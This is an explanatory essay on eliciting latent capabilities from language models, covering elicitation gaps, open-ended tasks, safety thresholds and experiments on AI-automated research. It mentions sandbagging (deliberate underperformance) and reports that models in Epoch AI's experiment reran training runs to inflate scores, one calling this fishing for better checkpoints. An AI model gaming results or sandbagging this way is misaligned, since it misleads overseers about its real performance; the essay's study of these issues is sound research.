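# Eliciting latent capabilities from language models with self-play and distillation, and whether weak elicitation hides progress on open-ended tasks

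## What latent ability and open-ended tasks are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. How well it does a task depends on how people ask, which tools they supply and what further training they give it. A *latent capability* is an ability that the model does not show by default but could show after modest changes of this kind. Developers want to find latent capabilities in order to use them, and people who assess AI systems for danger want to find them before somebody else does. This is easier with exam questions and programming exercises, which come with answer keys and tests, than with open-ended tasks such as planning research or writing an essay, where nobody can quickly establish that a result is good. When a model does poorly at an open-ended task, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or nobody has yet found how to bring it out.

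### From base model to working system

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting *base model* only continues the text it receives. If it receives a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions in the training text. That text includes both expert and muddled writing, so a base model's first reply is a poor guide to the best reply it could produce.

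Further training, or post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The score is a *verifiable reward* when a computer can work it out automatically, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a final answter with the key. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives three conditions for this kind of training: it must be possible to start a fresh attempt, to make many attempts efficiently, and to reward each one automatically. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning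 with verifiable rewards had become the standard new stage of training by the end of the year, and that models trained this way had developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

*Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies of itself to work with. A model in a bare chat window has to write a program in one go, but the same model with a command line can run the program, read the error message and try again. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffolding together, though people usually report it as the model's alone.

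### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

*Elicitation* is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task, by prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The *elicitation gap* (some writers call it an overhang) is the difference between a model's usual performance and its performance under better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap directly. If a new prompt raises a score from 40 to 60, the gap was at least 20 points, but if ten new prompts fail to raise the score, another prompt might still raise it.

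Small losses in elicitation can add up. If nine features of a test (the prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and so on) each retain 95% of what the model could do, together they retain 63%. At 90% each, they retain 39%. This calculation, from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), assumes that the losses are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a strong setting on one feature can make up for a weak one on another. Their audit of what 18,574 academic papers evaluating language models disclose is firmer evidence. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts state whether the researchers had reasoning mode switched on. When such a paper says that AI cannot do something, readers often can't judge how large the elicitation gap was.

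People who assess danger need an upper limit on what a model can do, not just a good attempt at eliciting it. Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines elicitation in this stricter sense, as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform in a given deployment. Clymer distinguishes two things one might want to bound.

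*Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what people could get out of the model by prompting it, scaffolding it or training it further. Testers stand in for those people, and the bound holds if the testers are more capable. A team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatches lone terrorists, but it does not outmatch everyone who works with openly released models. Those people's methods also keep improving after the test, so the bound can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

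*Generalization-bounding elicitation* bounds what a model might do in deployment when something in its inputs triggers behaviour that the test did not, whether or not anyone intends this. A model may score low on a test because its training left it with a tendency to avoid tasks that look harmful, or because it learned to imitate people and so approaches an unusual task as a person would, even when another method would suit it better. It might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers commonly respond by fine-tuning the model on the task itself, so that training penalises whatever was lowering the score.

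Clymer wrote about risk but notes that the same analysis applies to getting useful safety research out of capable models. For that purpose, the human-bounding sense is closest to what a developer wants to know, which is how much more people could get from the model they already have. The other sense covers ability that might appear without anyone looking for it.

### What a failed prompt can mean

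Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a short speech in Welsh for his grandmother's birthday, and the speech is stiff and full of mistakes. The model may lack the skill because its training text contained very little Welsh. In that case, rewording the request won't help, and only training on much more Welsh text would. Or the model may have the skill, but this request didn't elicit it. Asked in English, it produced a nearly word-for-word translation of an English speech, but it writes idiomatic Welsh when the prompt opens with a couple of good Welsh speeches. Or the model may have the skill but use it unreliably, so that only one draft in ten is good and he happened to get one of the others.

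He can investigate by trying better prompts, which would expose a skill that his first request failed to draw out, and by repeating the request, which would expose an unreliable one. If each draft has an independent one-in-ten chance of being good, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of twenty drafts is good. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. But he still has to pick out the good draft, and the twenty drafts are not much use to him if he reads no Welsh. Training has the same problem, because reinforcement learning can make a rare good attempt common only if something marks it as good.

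The borders between these cases are less sharp than the story suggests. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero. Even a model that knows almost no Welsh could in principle write the perfect speech, so possibility in principle is useless as a test of ability. They propose asking what a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training, and they call this set of behaviours its *accessible support*. Some of these behaviours appear in ordinary use, while others appear only when people sample many times. Behaviours that depend on a run of individually unlikely steps are near the edge of the set, and those that no realistic budget reaches are outside it. In their terms, training that makes accessible behaviour more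 frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the accessible set is capability creation.

This is a sensible way to draw the line, but where a behaviour falls depends on the model, the sampling method, how people score the results and how much they are willing to spend. Two researchers can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether an ability was latent, because one counts a month of fine-tuning as a modest change and the other does not.

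In practice, evaluators sort failures by how easily they can be fixed. A model may refuse a harmless request, say it cannot browse the web when it has a browser, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Sometimes the scaffolding has cut off half the instructions. A little training or a bug fix removes such failures on nearly any task, so they are weak evidence about the model's ability. Confusion about a difficult technical concept has no such obvious fix. Many failures fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, telling a model to check every step helps with a delicate calculation but uses up the budget on a long one.

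### Open-ended tasks

An *open-ended task* is one whose result has no quick, agreed check. Such tasks are also called "fuzzy" or "hard to verify". How hard a task is to check is separate from how hard it is to do. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places sudoku at one end of a range that runs through tasks that take about as much work to check as to do, and on to tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people.

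Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. Proportionality is a rather strong claim to make as a law, but the list is useful because tasks that people group together as open-ended lack different properties on it.

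Some tasks have *unclear goals*. For example, a manager might ask an engineer to tidy up a program when neither can specify beforehand what would count as tidy. The engineer works it out along the way, partly by noticing what the manager dislikes. A checker cannot test the result against a goal that nobody has stated. Sometimes people can state the goal afterwards, by doing the task themselves and then writing a specification that the finished work satisfies.

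Other tasks have a clear enough goal, but their results are *slow to check*. An experienced maintainer can judge in an afternoon whether a large change to a program will cause trouble for the people who maintain it. If grading one attempt takes a twentieth of the time the task itself takes, twenty gradings take as long as doing the task once. That is acceptable for an occasional test but impractical for reinforcement learning, which involves thousands of attempts. Still, of the obstacles to grading, slowness is the one engineering can most readily reduce. Wei observes that work done in advance can make checking faster. For example, once someone has written thorough tests for a programming problem, each solution takes seconds to mark. The nearest equivalent for open-ended work is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge, often another language model, uses to score an answer. How good a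 rubric is depends on how closely its scores match an expert's judgment.

People can check some results only much later. A business strategy or a forecast may be clear and easy to score once the outcome is known, but the outcome is years away, and spending more money does not bring it closer. Researchers can test a model on old questions whose answers are now known, provided its training text does not already contain those answers. For a new question, they have to wait or use a stand-in for the outcome.

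The hardest results to evaluate are those on which experts keep disagreeing. For example, they may still disagree two years from now about whether a given research programme for making AI safe is any good, or whether a proposed explanation of what happens inside a neural network is conceptually sound. A rubric for such results has no accepted answer to approximate, and training on one expert's scores would teach the model that expert's opinions.

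A doctoral student's research plan can combine all of these. It starts from a vague aim, takes a supervisor hours to assess properly, succeeds or fails only years later, and may divide the examiners even then. It also requires what researchers call *taste*, the ability to make good choices, such as which experiment to run, when no rule or test settles the matter. Some open-ended tasks are more within reach than others, though, because checks that only take a lot of work are likely to get easier well before experts resolve their disagreements.

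Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, seldom include open-ended tasks because benchmark builders need results they can grade. Long real-world projects involve a good deal of open-ended work, so benchmark scores tend to overstate how well a model would do on them. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and makes a model look less capable than it is. The same model can therefore get a high coding score that overstates how well it would handle long projects and a low research score that understates its research ability.

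Models do much better on easily checked tasks than on open-ended ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, well-elicited public models could complete about half of easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years. For models to complete 90% of them, the projects would have to be much shorter. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that models often produce work of little value when they do novel research from start to finish. It gives the usual explanation, which is that training on verifiable rewards favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. Karpathy writes that without such a reward, ability has to come from generalisation or from weaker means such as imitation.

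Several training methods try to elicit more of a model's ability without a person supplying every answer. In *self-play*, a model trains with opponents, problems or partners that it or its copies produce. With language models, this involves up to three roles: a proposer that sets tasks, a solver that attempts them and a judge that scores the attempts. *Distillation* trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model working with more help or computation, and the student learns to produce similar outputs without the extra help or computation. *Unsupervised elicitation* fine-tunes a model only on labels that it produced itself.

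How much these methods could achieve on open-ended tasks depends on what abilities the models already have. Some researchers think current models have a great deal of unused ability, including good judgment, that present methods fail to bring out. Others think the gap between what models can do and what they currently show is modest, and that a poor research plan is fair evidence of poor judgment. They disagree about how much better the same models would do at open-ended tasks if people could elicit their abilities there as thoroughly as they already do in mathematics and code.

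## The view that current models hold large unused ability

Writing in a personal capacity in 2026, Aaron Scher, a governance researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do with reasonable elicitation. As a test, Scher proposes the claim that today's best AIs could automate 95% of current AI research and development tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years with a tenth of the computing power used to pretrain them. Scher knows of no way to show that this claim is false, but expects most people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI to think it is, even those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years.

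One way to find unused ability would be to spend years trying to get the most out of a single model, using many methods on many tasks. Scher spends most of the argument explaining why this doesn't happen.

### Why thorough elicitation is rare

Developers replace models too quickly to draw out all of their ability. Scher estimates that a base model lasts a little under a year and a flagship model built on it only a few months. These estimates rest on rough figures, which Scher credits to ChatGPT, that Chinese companies release a new flagship base model about every eight months and OpenAI releases a new best model about every three and a half. Replacing a model can also save money. In an earlier post, Scher supposed that a model costs $250 million a month to run and that its successor costs 40% less. The successor would then save $100 million in its first month, which may be enough to pay for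 developing it. Researchers have a similar reason to drop an old model, since they could spend a month improving its results or spend it on a better model. A commenter on Scher's post compared this to computer chips, where manufacturers turned to putting several processors on one chip only after an easier way to make chips faster was no longer available.

The tasks people care about also change. Scher describes 2023 and 2024 as the years of chatbots, and 2025 and 2026 as mostly the years of coding agents. If developers focus on one kind of work at a time, there is a good deal of open-ended work they have yet to focus on.

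Scher also thinks that people define elicitation too narrowly. Some take it to mean only letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Scher's definition includes the usual methods, activation steering (adjusting the signals inside the network while it runs), and new methods of every kind. Including new methods makes an upper limit especially hard to set, because the limit would have to account for techniques that nobody has invented.

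Scher thinks the last models whose abilities people fully elicited were probably BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its close relatives. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, was an earlier example. Thousands of researchers spent years trying to get these networks to do different things. Scher finds it plausible that a few years of such work, with thousands of independent efforts and no new pretraining, would let current models automate almost all of today's AI research and a large share of other intellectual work. If so, existing models might still yield a lot of progress even if training new ones were banned.

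Scher's premise that developers replace base models quickly is weaker than it looks. Scher has also pointed to an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company stayed on one base model for twenty months, from GPT-4o in April 2024 until December 2025, because producing a new one is very hard. Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the company's next base model, code-named Spud, contained about two years' worth of research. Yet this period also provides some of the best evidence for Scher's conclusion, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those twenty months.

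### Abilities that people found late

Much of that improvement came from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, when people had already spent a year and a half trying many different prompts on GPT-4. One analysis of OpenAI's results attributes most of o1's gain to longer chains of thought, about thirty times longer in one example, and a smaller part to better answers at the same length. Reinforcement learning made the extra length useful. Anyone estimating in early 2024 how much prompting could still add would probably have missed this gain, which depended on a kind of training that no public model had yet had.

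Memory is a more modest example. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that two years earlier people at OpenAI would have expected long projects to require models that could take in extremely long texts at once. He said a model with a shorter limit instead gets "unreasonably far" if it can write notes to itself and read them later. This method is nearly all scaffolding, though its success may also have depended on newer models being better at deciding what to write down.

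Gabriel Alfour generalises from cases like these in the post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. When OpenAI released GPT-3, Alfour writes, nobody knew about most of the abilities it is now known to have. People found them later by playing with the model, building better scaffolding, learning to prompt and studying the network's internals. Alfour reports seeing the same thing with openly released models while working at the AI company Conjecture. Because companies now race to build the next model before anyone understands the current one, Alfour expects today's best models to have many undiscovered abilities. A developer could in principle get everything it can out of one model before starting the next, which would leave much less to discover.

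Brockman's recollections in the Stratechery interview are consistent with this view. Whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. They already had GPT-4 when they launched ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and Brockman did not foresee that people would love it. The company had been paying about 200 testers to use an early version. The episode shows that the people who know a model best can lose interest in it before the public has tried it. It is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because OpenAI misjudged how much people would want a chatbot that it already knew how to run.

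The word "overhang" has this same ambiguity. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, uses it for the lag between what AI can already do and what people and institutions do with it. Mollick writes that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work when someone guides them properly, and describes having Astra turn Zork, a text adventure game from 1977, into a 3D action game. Some people already know how to get this work out of the models, but most have not yet learned. Alfour's claim is about abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out. Slow adoption in workplaces, which is evidence of Mollick's kind of overhang, therefore gives almost no support to Alfour's claim.

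Commenters pressed Alfour for an example of something useful that current models could do but that nobody was getting from them. Alfour listed methods (better prompts, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding, sampling) and argued that people will know much better how to use models in three years, just as they know more now than three years ago, so a sceptic's failure to think of an example proves little. That is a fair point, but the answer does not name a task or indicate how much any of the methods would add.

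### Why hidden ability matters for safety thresholds

Alfour worries mainly about safety rules. Many AI companies have published policies that require them to have stronger security or other protections in place if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, as Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Painter directs policy at METR, an organisation that tests models for such abilities.

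Suppose a company promises to tighten its security once a model scores 50 on a test of cyberattack skill. Its testers get a score of 45, so it changes nothing. If someone who stole the model could use better methods to score 60, the model had already passed the threshold. The company could allow for this by acting at 35 instead, but to choose a safe margin it needs to know how big the elicitation gap might be, and Scher claims that nobody knows this. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy similarly lists an underdeveloped science of capability evaluation among the main problems with such tests, and says the effect of improvements made after pretraining is poorly understood.

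Alfour adds that the tests would be reliable only if evaluators were better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years. This seems right for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can take the weights back when methods improve. The requirement is too demanding for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because the company can test it again when a new method appears and restrict or withdraw it if the result is bad, though the company has to notice the method before its users do.

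Alfour suspects that people consistently underestimate the gap because they tend to treat unknown abilities as absent. In replies to commenters, Alfour was more measured about the trend, saying that the overhang had grown in some respects, because companies put so much into scaling, and shrunk in others, because people find the easiest improvements first.

### How much follows from a claim that nobody has refuted

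The thresholds argument holds even if the hidden ability is small or absent. A company that calls a model safe because it lacks some ability is claiming an upper limit on what the model can do, and has to defend that claim. Critics can fairly object that the company has not ruled the ability out.

Nobody has refuted Scher's test statement, but that is a poor reason to believe that the ability is there. The versions with 60% of tasks, or with two years instead of four, haven't been refuted either, and these statements can't all be equally likely. The opposite claim, that four years of work on today's models would yield very little, would also be hard to refute. If a team worked for four years and failed, that would make Scher's statement less likely but would not refute it, because another method might still work, just as another prompt might work after a run of failed ones.

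The argument therefore rests mainly on past cases, especially reasoning models. They show that a large gap between a model's ability and its observed performance can go unnoticed for a year or more while millions of people use the model. But they are a single case, which everyone cites because it was the most dramatic. Estimating how often such gaps exist would require counting the times people tried hard to improve an old model with little gain, and those attempts are less memorable.

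One reply to Scher's post objects that the phrase "95% of current AI R&D tasks" is vague, and that on some readings current models may already meet it without further elicitation. It adds that if the phrase means nearly full automation, trend extrapolation could narrow the range of plausible answers. The commenter admits this would be hard, but says people already have some less direct evidence. Others go further and argue that performance on tasks where developers have trained models heavily gives a rough bound on the gap on other tasks.

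Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did something close to what the reply suggests. They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested roughly 2,000 more. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after further training. This score is a practical ceiling that shows how far the most successful of many training recipes have taken base models pretrained with that much computation. For a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on very difficult science questions.

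To see whether the ceiling moves, they fitted it to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period scored above it. If base models generally had large unused abilities, the ceiling should have risen on every benchmark as people learned better ways to elicit them. On four of the six benchmarks it hardly moved, and the share of newer models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics it kept rising, but some of that rise may come from newer base models trained on better text rather than from better elicitation of existing abilities.

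The study has two large gaps for Scher's purposes. Its comparisons between periods run only from models released by mid-2024 to those of early 2025, in steps of about three months, whereas Scher's statement allows four years. All six benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, so a stable ceiling on them doesn't show how good a research plan the same models could write. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training recipe could raise the ceiling, which Scher expects to happen. Extrapolation also needs measurements that stay meaningful as models improve, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to Scher's statement are getting harder to measure. The trends still make some answers more likely than others, but less so for research than for exam questions.

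### Whether ability that takes years of training was latent

In Scher's statement, the team can use a tenth of the pretraining computation, which is an enormous amount for a recent model. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Yet developers already use computation on this scale after pretraining. A commenter on Alfour's post pointed out that xAI had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. The main advantage Scher's team would have over current developers is time, and in four years it could do much more than look for better prompts. It could hire experts to write thousands of worked examples of good research decisions, build new training environments and feed in results that nobody had when the base model was made.

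Whether the outcome would show that the ability was latent depends on what the team supplied during training. Li and Liu ask whether training makes reachable behaviour more frequent or extends what the model can reach. By this criterion, the choice of training method does not settle the question. Fine-tuning on examples can create a new capability if the examples contain information that the model lacked, and reinforcement learning can merely make a rare behaviour common. If a team got good research judgment from a model by rewarding the model's own best attempts, it would have a strong case that the model already had that judgment. If the team had to supply the judgment in thousands of expert examples, the model would have learned much of it from the experts.

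It is often hard to tell whether a model had a latent skill that needed some practice to come out or learned a new skill from new data. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions well before they were good at everyday software work, because they had never seen the messy programs that real companies have. From about the middle of 2025, a team collected training data and built environments to give them that experience, and by April 2026 Brockman considered the company level with its competitors. To tell which explanation fits this case, one would want to know how often the earlier models succeeded on such programs when they had hundreds of attempts, and how much new training it took to make success common.

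The distinction may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to pause the training of new models, because if four years of work would automate AI research, it would do so under either description. It matters more when asking whether today's models are already better at open-ended work than they look. Scher's statement could be true even if today's models have poor research judgment, since the four years of work might teach them good judgment. Evidence of hidden judgment would have to come from much smaller interventions, such as experiments in which researchers hide a known skill in a model and measure how little training brings it back.

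## The view that the gap is modest and weak judgment is real

One commenter on Alfour's post agreed that models have some unused ability but thought people could estimate a rough upper limit on it. The commenter, writing when GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model, guessed that the elicitation gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because developers had used large-scale reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that were easy to elicit.

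### A limit borrowed from checkable tasks

The argument starts from tasks on which developers train models heavily, such as programming exercises. Reinforcement learning makes a model produce its best attempts at these tasks often, so its score should be close to the most that anyone could get from it with a similar amount of computation per attempt. The commenter grants that the same model may be badly under-elicited on messier tasks. But if ideal elicitation would make it as good at those tasks as it already is at the heavily trained ones, the possible gain is limited to the difference between its two scores. For example, a model that completes 70% of day-long programming tasks and 40% of day-long research-planning tasks could gain at most about 30 points on research planning from better elicitation.

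The commenter thinks that assumption is conservative, but admits that it is not trivial to work out how performance carries over between fields. The assumption could fail in a particular field. For example, a model might be better at judging prose than at programming, in which case its programming score would not limit how well it could write. A day of human work is also a crude way to match the difficulty of tasks in different fields.

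Spending far more on computation for each task might also help. The commenter guessed that spending as much as a person's wages, or much more, could get from a current model what ordinary use would get from models 6 to 12 months later, though the cost would make this somewhat impractical. The commenter expected no more than that partly because GPT-5's high reasoning setting was already fairly expensive and "probably not a terrible use" of computation. Another commenter objected that this does not show there is little room for improvement, which seems right, because spending more could also be worthwhile. The first commenter also argued that existing methods show unimpressive returns as spending rises, which is better evidence but doesn't cover methods that nobody has tried.

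Another objection was that a rough bound is not enough to certify a model as safe, because an estimate based on familiar tasks leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. The objector also suggested, tentatively, that elicitation methods might gradually work less well as models become more advanced, so the gap could grow without any model deliberately underperforming. These concerns matter a great deal for safety thresholds, but less for a best guess about how much more useful today's models could be.

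The thread also contains some evidence about how much scaffolding improves performance. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% with a more elaborate setup. One commenter noted that METR had worked hard on scaffolding for its own tests and had beaten many commercial products on them. Even so, the commenter said, METR gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train better models. However, these are coding tasks, where developers' training had already elicited much of the models' ability.

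On messier tasks, the commenters disagreed about whether failures came from poor elicitation or weak ability, which would produce the same scores. In AI Village, agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals in public, and in Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending business. One commenter blamed poor elicitation for most of the agents' mistakes in both, having seen far fewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had better scaffolding and more training behind it. Another replied that this contrast proves little because models are worse at using graphical interfaces than at coding.

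The bounding argument has also become less reassuring since 2025, when it implied a fairly modest limit. Redwood Research estimated for March 2026 that well-elicited models could complete about half of easily checked software projects that take a person months or more. If that is right, the same argument would not rule out their completing months-long research projects too. Anyone who still thinks the gap is modest needs to explain why skill at easily checked work would not carry over to research.

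### Taste that does not transfer

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's April 2026 post, thinks models have "quite bad" taste and judgment in many fields, mostly those where reinforcement learning is harder to apply. He also thinks this taste and judgment are improving much more slowly than models' general skill as agents.

Greenblatt tentatively suggests that a model gets its taste either from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Taste doesn't transfer well between fields, so a model that has learned to recognise a bad program design may still choose the wrong experiment. Where developers have done little reinforcement learning, taste would improve only about as fast as pretraining, which Greenblatt estimates is perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress. If this is right, an upper limit based on programming scores would greatly overestimate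 how much elicitation could improve research judgment.

Much of the evidence is Greenblatt's experience of getting models to do AI safety research. The models, using scaffolding that coordinated several agents, completed pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was that they made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. In another task, the agents tried to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, and made perhaps as much progress as a strong professional would in a week. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

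Greenblatt ran this task and several large software projects more than once, with somewhat different prompts and scaffolding settings, and found the results surprisingly similar. This is modest evidence that the prompts were not the problem. But Greenblatt suspects that some of what looks like stupidity comes from misalignment or poor training incentives. An agent that declares a project finished too early may be doing what training rewarded, in which case the mistake is weak evidence of how well it could judge the work.

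Greenblatt has moved towards the opposite view on scaffolding. Very large tasks need more than a basic scaffold, and Greenblatt now thinks that better prompts and scaffolding would improve performance on them a good deal, as would training models to work within such systems, for example by writing better instructions for other agents. For METR's test tasks, however, Greenblatt expects at most a moderately big gain and thinks real limits on ability explain most of the remaining failures. These positions are compatible because a model can have a lot of unused capacity for organising a long project but little unused judgment about which project is worth doing.

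### What faster pretraining would imply

If taste comes largely from pretraining, it should improve faster when pretraining improves faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other methods used to build AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

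*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. On Greenblatt's account, taste in fields with little reinforcement learning should have improved slowly until then and much faster since. Greenblatt wrote in April that pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026 and that weak taste might then improve rapidly.

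Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If the account is right, GPT-5.2 should have had little better taste than GPT-4 in any field where OpenAI had not trained it specifically. Experts could test this by blindly comparing research plans from the two models.

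It is unclear how long the faster decline in loss will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, starting with the model code-named Spud. If so, taste might improve sharply once and then return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, a worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

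Even if the acceleration lasts, a fall in loss need not bring an equal gain in ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly released reasoning models after adjusting for their base models' loss. At a fixed loss, scores on Epoch AI's general capability index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If pretraining accounts for the rest, it contributes about half of overall progress, near the upper end of the third to a half that Greenblatt's estimate implies. But the index combines benchmark scores, so it is a poor guide to taste.

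Such indexes have not shown the break seen in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Loss therefore cannot measure the taste that a model gains from training in a particular field, which is the other source in Greenblatt's account.

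### Two tests of open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

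On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But Sol's technique made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the comparison used similar training times and counted only the parts of the technique within the task's rules. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

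Epoch AI also tried making the task easier. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and in a separate run Fable 5 received its full text. None of them matched the original result. Astra came closest of all the models by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 started building it but stopped after several negative experiments. If the first two models had lacked only the idea, the paper should have closed most of the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck. Fable 5.1 also seems to have shown poor judgment, since it abandoned a method that works.

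Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional GPU time and web access to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference submissions, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

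The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they rejected those hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, many of which were made up or selected by hand. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its model usage budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffolding, and saw nearly all the same failures.

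The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could explain a harsh score, but it hardly explains why an agent stopped exploring 37 hours early.

Newer models still fall short on less ambitious work. Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of those models nor the four others in a later round met the standard for employees.

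Evidence from inside an AI company is more favourable to the models. Davidson concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is "already much better at AI research" than Davidson had realised, and that additional AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of research (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A large speed-up is also compatible with weak taste. Greenblatt expects AIs that work like very fast engineers with mediocre taste to accelerate research considerably while people supply ideas and some of the judgment.

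### Missing skill or poor elicitation

Neither experiment can establish that the models lack research judgment. The agents left some of their budgets unspent, and an agent that stops early may be able to do better. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for longer and gave them an extra day, but this did not solve the problem. That result counts against the simplest explanation, that nobody had asked for more thorough work, but it does not show what training could do.

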